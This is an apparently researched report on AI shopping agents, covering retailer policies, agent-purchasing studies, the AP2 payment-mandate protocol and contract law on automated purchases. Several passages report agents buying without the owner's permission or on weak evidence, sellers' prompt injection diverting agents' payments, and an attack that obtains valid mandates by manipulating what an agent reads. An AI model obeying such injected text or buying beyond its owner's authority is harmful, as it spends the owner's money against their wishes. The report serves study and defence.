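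Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would allow agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. The fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout, while the television shopping company QVC lets them complete purchases.

The last two columns of this table are inferences from the rules, not the companies' own accounts.

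| Retailer | Rule for outside agents | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them | Keeps its advertising audience, its customer data and a market for its own agents | Loses sales to people who want another company's agent |
| Walmart | Admits approved agents within limits set by the customer | Gets sales from AI services and keeps some control of the basket | Loses some advertising views and the chance to influence the first choice of product |
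| Home Depot | Admits agents that identify themselves and the customer | Gets sales and knows who is buying | Faces easier comparison with rivals, and loses agents that won't identify the customer |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's tools, but not to agents at its own checkout | Reaches Google's users | Depends on Google for these sales |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases | Puts few obstacles in the way of a sale | Has fewer chances to interest the customer in something else |

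Advertising alone cannot explain why Amazon shuts outside agents out. *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026) identifies the same threat to both companies, yet Walmart does not shut agents out. Amazon may have less to lose by refusing them if most shoppers will come to it anyway. PYMNTS reports that 59.7 per cent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on Amazon's own website.

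### Sellers' objections

Retailers also give reasons unrelated to price competition or advertising. Server load was central to eBay's case, but this objection applies better to a company that copies a whole catalogue every day than to an agent shopping for one person. In the WebMall tests, GPT-5.4 took about 25 steps to search four shops, which is not much more than a careful person might need. The load could still become a problem if millions of owners had their agents check a price every hour. A product feed or a limit on requests would prevent much of this load without a ban.

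*Fraud and security* are harder to dismiss, since an agent may hold a customer's password and card number. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods, because it used them from secure storage. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court considered Amazon's evidence of cyber risks weak. Only one of the risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The court was judging one product, and a badly built agent could be much more dangerous. But a shop can reduce one of the main risks and still admit agents, as Walmart does with its rule that they never see card details.

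Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The court found little evidence that Amazon would lose customers' goodwill as a result, partly because those customers had chosen to use the Assistant. The concern is still reasonable, because agents in Steiner and colleagues' tests sometimes picked the wrong variant, and a shop that sends a customer the wrong memory module may have to handle the return even if the agent made the mistake.

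The last objection is about *customer relations*. Amazon complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Those pages may help a customer find the right printer cartridge, but they also let Amazon promote other goods, so it is hard to separate the customer's interest from the seller's.

### The case for the buyer's agent

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at a checkout. Nobody thinks Apple needs a shop's permission for that. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously while Safari does not. This difference may justify a spending limit or an extra security check, but it is less clear why it should give a shop a say in whether customers get help finding a cheaper product.

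Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app runs a business between restaurants and their customers, and customers may blame the restaurant for a late or cold meal. Someone who sends a friend to collect dinner does not normally ask the restaurant first. Muse and the Assistant act on one customer's instructions, as the friend does, but like a delivery app, each is run by a large company that can use it to steer many customers at once.

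The strongest practical argument for a right to use an agent is that, without it, shops will choose which agents their customers can use. A customer who can use only Amazon's assistant on Amazon has no independent help deciding whether to buy elsewhere. The appeals court accepted part of this argument when it wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners were best positioned to guard against agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). That is a good reason to let website owners set safety conditions, but it does not justify conditions that mainly prevent customers from comparing shops.

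These interests conflict most directly over whether agents identify themselves. A shop can set sensible limits on an agent that identifies itself, but can also block it. If an agent hides that it is an agent, the shop can do neither, and customers lose any safeguards meant for agents. Agent developers would have less reason to hide their agents if shops committed to admitting every agent that met published conditions.

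Customers may also have reasons not to identify themselves before they buy. IntelliShopper, Menczer and colleagues' agent, sent its users' requests through a separate server to hide who was shopping. A shop that recognised a wealthy or impatient customer could charge them more. But IntelliShopper did not handle purchases, and a shop has a much better claim to know who is buying than who is looking, so Home Depot's condition would be easier to defend if it applied only at the checkout.

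### Which failures standards would have cured

If missing standards were the main obstacle, every shop could have helped prevent most of these failures by describing its products, prices and ordering steps in a common format that any agent could use.

| What happened | Would perfect standards have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| BargainFinder found nothing at two stores | Probably, if its code was out of date |
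| Three stores blocked BargainFinder | No |
| Excite replaced Jango with a service driven by sellers | Perhaps, by reducing the cost of maintenance, but Jango would still have needed an income |
| eBay kept Bidder's Edge out | Probably not; a more efficient interface could have reduced the load, but eBay could still have refused a licence |
| Amazon tried to keep Comet out and blocked Muse | No, because reading the site was not the problem |
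| Merchants that want agents' business lack suitable data | Yes, if standards included the data the merchants now lack |

The data problem in the last row may be widespread. A survey by PYMNTS found that only 15 per cent of merchants had product data ready for agents. Language models can make up for some of the shortcomings in this data, but they cannot supply a delivery charge or warranty term that the merchant never published.

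Fewer shops refuse agents, but they include some of the most important. Bidder's Edge lost most of the auctions in its database when it lost access to eBay. Counting the shops that block agents understates the effect of blocking, because an agent that can't use Amazon may miss the cheapest offer even if it can use thousands of smaller shops.

Fasli expected sellers to cooperate once shopbots could compare more than price, and this has only partly happened. Current agents can read delivery and warranty terms, and Walmart and Home Depot are willing to admit them under conditions. But Amazon objects to losing control of how its customers shop, and better comparisons do not resolve that objection.

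## How an owner's wishes become instructions and limits

Even at a shop that admits agents, an agent can buy well only if it knows what its owner wants. It needs to know which features matter, how much extra they are worth, and when to stop and ask. Kirrane's 2021 review of research on web agents lists about twenty requirements for such programs, and five of them concern the owner most directly:

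- *Autonomy*: the agent manages its own actions without the owner stepping in.
- *Rationality*: it does nothing that works against its goals.
- *Responsibility*: it stays within the authority its owner has given it.
- *Privacy*: it protects information about its owner.
- *Verification*: people can check that it worked as expected. An agent that makes plans should also be able to explain which sources it used and why it chose as it did.

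Research on responsibility was especially thin. Several papers used the word, but only for things like how long a program keeps data or which component does which job. The papers that proposed tools and standards did not mention responsibility. Researchers had worked on privacy but had not applied most of that work to web agents. They usually tested their systems with simulations or formal checks, and rarely with people.

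Kirrane also found no standard way to write down an owner's goal, and suggested borrowing the methods software engineers use to find out what users need. Language models have since made part of this easier, because an owner can state a goal in ordinary words. But a request for "a good camera for about £450" doesn't specify whether £450 is a limit or a rough guide, or what the owner means by "good".

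### Preferences as a score

Economists describe preferences with a *utility function*, a rule that gives better options higher scores. Guttman and colleagues explain that Tete-a-Tete's shopping agents used one to rank merchants' offers on several terms besides price. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the owner in the camera example would like two years' cover but does not insist on it. The owner would pay £2 to get the camera a day sooner and £20 for each year of cover. The agent can calculate an adjusted cost for each offer by adding £2 per day of waiting to the price and subtracting £20 per year of cover. Shop D is a new, cheaper competitor.

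| Offer | Full price | Delivery | Cover | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | £480 | 3 days | 2 years | £446 |
| Shop B | £483 | 2 days | 2 years | £447 |
| Shop D | £450 | 7 days | None | £464 |

Shop D has the lowest price, but it is the worst choice for this owner. The £30 saving over Shop A does not make up for the missing cover and slower delivery.

Suppose the owner is leaving on a trip in two days and wants the camera for it, but didn't think to say so. The agent will choose Shop A, and the camera will arrive a day too late. Nothing in the calculation would show that a fact was missing. The agent should first exclude every offer that misses the deadline and only then compare the rest. Giving delivery a higher weight would not be enough. At £4 a day, Shop B would win, but a cheap enough camera that arrived next week would still beat Shop B's offer.

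Owners may also find it hard to put a figure on a day's delay. An alternative is to estimate the weights from people's past purchases. In *Designing a Better Shopbot*, Montgomery, Hosanagar and colleagues (2001) used weights that Smith and Brynjolfsson had estimated from book purchases through DealTime. By these estimates, buyers would pay about 10 cents to avoid a day's delay, and $2.46 more to get a book from Amazon than from a little-known store.

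The estimates also suggest a problem with learning an owner's wishes from behaviour. Buyers disliked a dollar of shipping almost twice as much as a dollar of the book's price. With those weights, an agent would choose a book at $15 with free shipping over the same book at $11 plus $3 for shipping. It would be copying what its owner tends to do, but few owners would ask it to pay an extra dollar for the same book.

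### The cost of waiting and comparing

A search also takes the owner's time. In October 2001, someone looking for Tom Clancy's novel *The Bear and the Dragon* on DealTime would have waited 30 seconds for 57 offers, priced from $16.45 to $40.22. Montgomery and colleagues thought many people might do better to go straight to their favourite store, so they subtracted the inconvenience of waiting and comparing from the value of the best offer.

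They assumed that each second of waiting cost a buyer 1 cent and that each one-second comparison cost 10 cents. To compare P offers with A attributes each, a buyer made (P − 1) × (A − 1) comparisons. Three offers with four attributes each therefore took six comparisons, which cost about 60 cents.

The researchers then simulated a search of 28 online bookstores. Ninety per cent of the time, a buyer would prefer a favourite store to a shopbot that queried every store and showed every offer. An improved shopbot queried only the stores likely to have good offers and showed only the best of what it found. Buyers would prefer it to their favourite store more than three-quarters of the time. In one version, it queried ten stores, found 32 combinations of store and delivery method, and showed 12 of them.

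The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of comparing. By the same formula, comparing DealTime's 57 offers on four attributes would cost about $17, more than the cheapest copy of the book, but real shoppers can sort the list by price and read the first few lines. The simulation also assumed that the buyer's favourite store was the best single store to search, which a real buyer might not know. Montgomery and colleagues did not claim that their settings were correct, and found that the ordinary shopbot did much better when comparing cost no more than waiting.

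The model still helps explain why a more complete search may not serve an owner better. Fewer than 6 per cent of home Internet users visited a shopbot in an average month in 2001–02, while 66 per cent visited an online retailer. Waiting matters less when a current agent works in the background, but the owner still has to put effort into comparing the results if the agent hands over all of them.

### How much an agent may do alone

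An owner can save this effort by letting the agent decide more, but then has fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Four degrees of autonomy cover most shopping.

| Degree | What the agent does | Errors it can prevent | Attention it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Lists the offers it finds | A poor choice by the agent, since it makes none | Comparing all the offers, then buying |
| Recommend | Suggests one offer or a few | Buying an unsuitable suggestion, but not missing a better offer the agent left out | Judging the suggestions, then buying |
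| Ask before buying | Prepares the order and waits for approval | A wrong variant, an unexpected charge or an unwanted duplicate, if the owner notices it | One decision for each purchase |
| Buy within limits | Pays if the offer meets the owner's conditions | Only breaches of the conditions the owner thought to set | Setting the limits, then checking purchases afterwards |

Asking the owner works less well when the agent does it too often. An owner who has approved fifty correct orders for printer ink may approve the next one without reading it. Asking is also too slow for some purchases. An agent that bids on eBay five seconds before an auction closes needs its owner's maximum bid in advance.

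Current consumer agents can reach the last two degrees. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts that their owners connect. Meta's Muse can also pay on its owner's behalf. But an agent that can pay may still need to ask first, and the shop may also set rules on this, such as the approvals and spending caps that Walmart planned.

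Most people seem to want a shopping agent to stop before completing a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 per cent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

An experiment compared the decisions of sixteen language models with those of fifteen people. Each person read descriptions of a shopper and a product, took the shopper's place, and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. The 270 cases covered clothing and hotel bookings. In the most favourable cases, the product or hotel suited the shopper, the price was normal and the purchase could be returned or cancelled. Even then, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, usually choosing to have the agent ask first.

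The models were much better at following a price limit than at using judgement. When the price was 20 per cent above the shopper's stated limit, they went ahead with the purchase in less than 1 per cent of cases. When it was below the limit, under the neutral and more permissive instructions, they went ahead at least 91 per cent of the time, whether the product cost an eighth of the limit or nine-tenths of it. They also went ahead 89 per cent of the time when the product was described as a poor match for the shopper's taste.

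The models also bought products when the product information did not settle the shopper's main concern, for example because reviews disagreed about the fit. In 60 per cent of these purchases, the model had already recorded that the evidence was missing or contradictory.

When the owner told the models to buy only if certain and otherwise to ask, they almost never bought on weak evidence, but they also held back from many purchases that people would have allowed. When the owner told them just to buy the best match, some models bought on weak evidence nearly every time.

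Shimizu and colleagues reached a better compromise by adding a second, cheaper model that checked only whether the product information answered the shopper's concern. This check stopped all the purchases based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. However, the researchers had planted the gaps and conflicts in short, tidy product descriptions, so the check may work less well on real shops' pages.

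No single setting would have suited everyone, because the fifteen people often disagreed about the same case. A simple statistical model that learned from 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79 per cent. The researchers also turned each person's answers into a short list of rules and gave it to the shopping models. Without the rules, the models bought in 39 to 87 per cent of the cases where the person had not allowed it. With the rules, they bought in 11 to 48 per cent of those cases, but they also missed more purchases that people had allowed.

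These figures come from a small group of the researchers' acquaintances and colleagues, who were not spending their own money, so the figures are better evidence of how models respond to limits than of how much freedom the public would give the models. They suggest that an owner should state an important limit as a number or a clear condition, because the models often didn't act on a general description of the owner's taste.

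### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when owners trade real belongings through agents that they instruct once and then cannot direct further. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude, its model, interviewed each one for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which they received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

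The agents traded in channels on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol. In Kasbah, by contrast, agents could exchange only two kinds of request, and owners could change their agents' settings throughout the day.

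Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. The participants did not know about this difference. Run A was the real one, in which people exchanged the goods their agents had traded.

In that run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants' ratings averaged close to 4, the score for a deal that was fair to both sides. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

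The other runs let Anthropic compare the two models for the same people and goods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling an item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
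| Price when buying an item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the goods' average price of about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The estimates include only deals that went through, so they could overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

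The owners did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku at 4.06. In the survey, participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A group of 28 is too small to show that owners can't tell the difference, and the ranking did not measure prices alone. Someone could reasonably prefer overpaying by $3 for a lamp they wanted to getting a bargain on a mug. The equal fairness ratings are stronger evidence of the problem. An owner who sees only a completed deal can't easily know what another agent would have paid, so they would need an outside comparison to check it, such as recent prices for similar goods.

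Instructions about bargaining style had no clear effect. Some people asked for a friendly agent, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit to sellers from aggressive instructions, and buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less. People chose their own styles, so this was a weaker test than the comparison of models, which were assigned at random. Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

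In Kasbah, by contrast, the owner's choice of strategy directly set how fast an agent's price changed. A language model has to interpret an instruction to be tough, and it can change its tone without changing its offers. The agents in Project Deal could change their tone. One employee, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept it up throughout.

Rowan's agent also announced publicly that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. It is impossible to tell whether this affected the price, but a seller can use a buyer's limit to decide how much to ask. Protecting an owner's privacy therefore includes not revealing the most they would pay. Even the price filter in an ordinary catalogue search can reveal this to a shop.

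One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had modelled his taste. But liking a kind of snowboard doesn't mean wanting a second one, and the interview apparently had not made this clear. If the agent had asked before buying, he could have stopped the purchase in a few seconds.

The results may not carry over well to ordinary shopping. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues they would meet when they exchanged the goods. Most of the goods were cheap, the budget was a gift from the employer, and nobody had set out to exploit the agents. Only 52 of the 69 people finished the survey. The experiment shows that current models can carry out this kind of trade from a brief interview, but it is a poor guide to how they would do against professional sellers.

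### When sellers adapt to agents

A seller who knows how agents choose can change their offers to suit them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied agents' choices in a simulated shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked models to choose something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

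Some tests had only one sensible answer. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9 per cent of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed more than 63 per cent of the time when the discount was 1 per cent. The models made fewer mistakes with larger discounts, so an owner would tend to lose little on each purchase, but a seller couldn't count on a small price cut to win the sale.

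Position had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row increased its chance of being chosen roughly as much as halving its price. In a real shop, a high position might indicate that a product is popular, but here positions were random and unrelated to quality.

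An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. A shop could therefore steer agents towards its highest-margin products by labelling them "Overall Pick", even if the agents ignored its advertisements.

The owner's instructions only partly corrected these biases. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, the effect largely remained, even when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Telling them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's label. This fits with how the models kept to price ceilings, since in both cases the owner named something the model could measure.

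The researchers then had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the tests this made no significant difference. In the rest the effect could be very large, and one phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share. A clearer description may help a buyer, so not all of this gain is manipulation. But the product and its price had not changed, and the agent had no statement of an owner's needs to judge the new wording against.

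In a second simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), sellers had their own agents and some of them lied. The artificial customers wanted particular dishes and amenities from a restaurant, or particular services from a building contractor. A customer's utility was the value of getting everything they had asked for, minus the price. If anything was missing, the value was zero but the customer still paid.

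Some models came close to the highest possible total utility when the search returned the three best matches. With a more realistic search, lengthening the list of results from 3 restaurants to 100 reduced total utility by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Montgomery and colleagues had worried about the burden of long lists on people, but it seems agents can also choose worse when they have more to consider.

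One likely reason is that the agents accepted offers too quickly. They chose the first proposal between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever the third. This does no harm if the later proposals are no better, but an agent that pays before they arrive can't know that. Favouring the first proposal also gives sellers a reason to reply faster instead of improving their food or lowering their prices.

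The dishonest sellers used fake awards, invented customer numbers, false warnings about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent (*prompt injection*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. Prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller. Bansal and colleagues tested no models released after 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

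Shimizu and colleagues' 2026 experiment included some newer models and still found large differences between them. When an otherwise suitable product came from a new seller with no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought it, while the least cautious models bought it at least 93 per cent of the time. Under the most permissive instruction, a low-stock warning made the models more likely to buy a product that lacked the information the shopper needed.

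Developers could reduce some of these biases without waiting for better models. An agent that receives a list of products can shuffle it several times and see whether its choice changes. It can also set a deadline for proposals and compare them only after it passes, as buyers' agents did in FIPA's contract net. To detect a false award or an invented review, the agent would still need evidence from someone other than the seller.

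## Who authorised the purchase, and who bears a mistake

A seller that receives an order from an agent wants to know which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, and what it may commit that person to. Home Depot's condition that agents identify themselves and their customers addresses the first two points, and Walmart's spending caps address the third.

### Why a password or card number is not enough

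An agent could log in with its owner's saved password and pay with a saved card. The shop would recognise the owner's account, but couldn't tell whether the owner, the agent or a thief was using it. The password would also let the agent do everything the account allows, such as changing the delivery address. The card number wouldn't hold the agent to a $300 limit, and anyone who copied it could try it at another shop.

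Payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Login systems were not designed for agents acting on someone's behalf either, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely tell one another what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is drafting a framework for sharing this information.

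### Signed requests and limited tokens

A digital signature can show which agent sent a request. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature from each request, and the shop checks it with the public key. If someone changes the quantity from 1 to 10 along the way, the check fails. If the request also contains the time and a number that the agent uses only once, the shop can reject a copy that arrives later.

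The signature identifies the company's key but not the customer. To connect the two, the customer can log in to the shop and grant the agent limited access without giving it the password.

A *payment token* is a code that stands in for a card number. The customer's bank or digital wallet can restrict it to one shop, a maximum amount and a short period, so a thief who copies it can do little with it. But a $300 limit doesn't prevent an agent from buying the wrong product for $300 or less.

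### What a mandate adds

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to connect a payment with the owner's instructions. More than 60 companies supported its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what an owner has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In the first version, an intent mandate recorded the owner's instruction and a cart mandate recorded approval of a particular purchase, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). A third mandate covered payment.

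The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay. Each can be *open*, setting limits before the agent has found an offer, or *closed*, authorising one particular order. Owners who are present can approve the closed mandates themselves, while those who want the agent to work alone approve open mandates in advance.

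The specification treats a language-model agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary, predictable code therefore has to check the mandates, and the screen where the owner approves them (the *trusted surface*) must not depend on a language model.

### One purchase with a $300 limit

Suppose an owner tells an agent, "Buy me a new Example 50 mm lens for my camera, for up to $300 in total."

1. **The agent drafts the limits.** The open checkout mandate contains the lens's product number and the condition "new". The open payment mandate contains the $300 limit and an expiry date. Both include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
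2. **The owner approves them.** The trusted surface displays the limits, and the owner confirms them. The owner can now leave.
3. **The shop makes an offer.** The lens costs $262.50, tax is $21.00 and delivery is $8.50, for a total of $292.00. The shop signs these terms.
4. **The agent commits to the order.** It creates the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a *hash* of the shop's signed offer, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the offer by even a cent.
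5. **The wallet checks the payment.** The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the owner's wallet provider. The provider checks the signatures, the expiry date and the amount, then issues a payment token for this order.
6. **The shop checks the order.** It receives the token and the checkout mandates, and confirms that the hash matches its offer and that the lens meets the owner's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment.
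7. **The agent receives receipts.** The shop confirms the order and the processor confirms the payment. Each receipt refers to the matching closed mandate.

If delivery had cost $20, the total would have been $303.50 and the wallet provider would have refused to issue a token. The agent has to wait for a refusal before it tries the mandate again, which is meant to stop it from buying two lenses. But if the owner gave two agents separate $300 mandates, they could still spend $600 between them, much as some owners' agents overspent in Kasbah.

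The agent sends the open payment mandate to the wallet provider, so the shop does not need to see the $300 limit. This removes one way for the shop to learn how much the owner is willing to pay.

The limits have to be precise enough for a program to check. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 must define its format and a method for testing it. This is easy for "up to $300" but harder for "fits my camera", which requires data about lens mounts that the shop and the agent interpret in the same way. So mandates again require a shared vocabulary, though only for the conditions that the owner wants programs to enforce.

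### The dispute

Three weeks later, the owner complains that the lens doesn't fit the camera. An investigator collects the mandates and receipts, recalculates the hash of the shop's offer, and checks that the records match. The records show which limits the owner approved and which offer the agent accepted.

This shop has signed its offer, unlike the four merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined in detail. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* also requires the agent's side to sign the full checkout response, including the shop's signature. But AP2 does not prescribe what the offer contains, so the evidence will include a promise about compatibility or warranty only if the shop put it in the offer.

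In this case the shop delivered exactly the lens in the mandate. The owner had said "for my camera", but the agent left this out of the limits and the owner did not notice. The signatures prove which keys signed which records and that nobody has altered the records since. They can't prove that the owner read the limits carefully, that the agent understood the instruction, or that the shop described the lens accurately.

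Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed how attackers could exploit this gap. They found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own. In their attacks, an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads before the signing can get a valid mandate for a purchase the owner did not want, without forging a signature.

AP2 also leaves open how to settle disputes and how long to keep the records. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced it would develop specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's framework for recording what a user has authorised. The alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. Their involvement could help with disputes, because card networks already have rules for deciding who pays when a customer disputes a charge.

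### When software makes a contract

The signed records help establish what happened, but contract law determines whether the owner has to pay. In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

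The official comments describe the program as a tool of the person who uses it, and say the intention needed for a contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The owner of the lens therefore can't escape the contract just by pointing out that the agent placed the order.

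UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they do not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

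| Text | Rule on automated contracts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 | Programs can form a contract without human review | 49 US states and the District of Columbia, but not New York |
| E-SIGN Act | An electronic agent's involvement does not by itself invalidate a contract, provided its action is legally attributable to the person bound | US federal law; a state that adopts the uniform act can generally apply that instead |
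| UNCITRAL Model Law | An automated action is attributed to the system's user unless the parties agree otherwise | Nowhere until a country enacts it |

The US entries follow *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. Massachusetts, for example, has enacted the uniform rule in nearly identical wording (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). New York's law on electronic signatures doesn't mention electronic agents, but courts there may look to the federal act. UNCITRAL (2026) recorded no enactment of the Model Law in its status overview of 1 September 2026.

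The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). The institute is a private body, so these rules are also only proposals.

### Typing errors and unexpected outputs

Section 10 of the US uniform act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a customer types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site gives them no chance to correct it. The customer can cancel the effect of the error by promptly notifying the shop, following its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The rule usually doesn't apply if the site shows a confirmation page, because the page gives the customer a chance to notice the error.

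According to the official comments, the protection covers only errors made by individuals. If the customer's agent orders 11 lenses by mistake, the customer has to rely on other rules, mainly the general law of mistake. The same seems true if the customer types 11 into their own agent, since the section refers to the electronic agent "of another person". So a person who delegates a purchase can have less protection than one who places the order directly.

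Section 10 has another rule that could matter for mandates. If two parties agree on a procedure to detect errors in the messages between them, and only one follows it, that party can cancel the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check mandates but skipped the check might therefore be unable to enforce an order that someone had altered in transit.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law prevents a seller from relying on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. Countries that enact the law can leave this article out. According to UNCITRAL, a business by default bears the risk of its own system's output, and article 8 is a limited exception.

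Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and an agent that orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. If the delivery address is an ordinary home, the seller arguably should suspect a mistake. The seller would have no such reason to suspect a mistake in an order for one unsuitable lens.

### Three errors and who pays

The outcomes below are the likely ones under general US contract law, if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

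| What went wrong | Is the owner bound? | Who bears the loss at first? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an accurate description | Usually | The owner |
| The shop's description was wrong | The owner can usually reject the goods or claim compensation | The shop |
| A third party misled the agent | Usually, if the shop was not involved and had no reason to suspect it | The owner |

**The agent misreads the description.** The shop correctly lists the lens as fitting mount A, but the agent confuses this with mount B, the mount on the owner's camera. The shop supplied what it described and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Unless the shop accepts returns, the owner has paid $292 for a lens they can't use. In the European Union, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so the owner would lose only the return postage.

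The owner might also try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Proskauer found that the terms for early agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, but the owner would have to sue, and the lens cost only $292.

**The shop's data are wrong.** If the shop lists the lens as fitting mount B and it does not, the shop has sold something that does not match its description. It makes little difference whether a person or an agent read the listing. The owner still has to prove what the shop listed at the time, and a signed offer that includes the mount would prove it.

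The opposite case is harder. Suppose the shop enters $29.20 instead of $292 and an agent buys the lens at once. A human buyer who noticed an obvious pricing error might be unable to hold the shop to that price, but the owner here never saw it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a person knows or intends when a program acts for them, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at how the person had designed and used the system, which would count against an owner whose agent was built to look for pricing errors.

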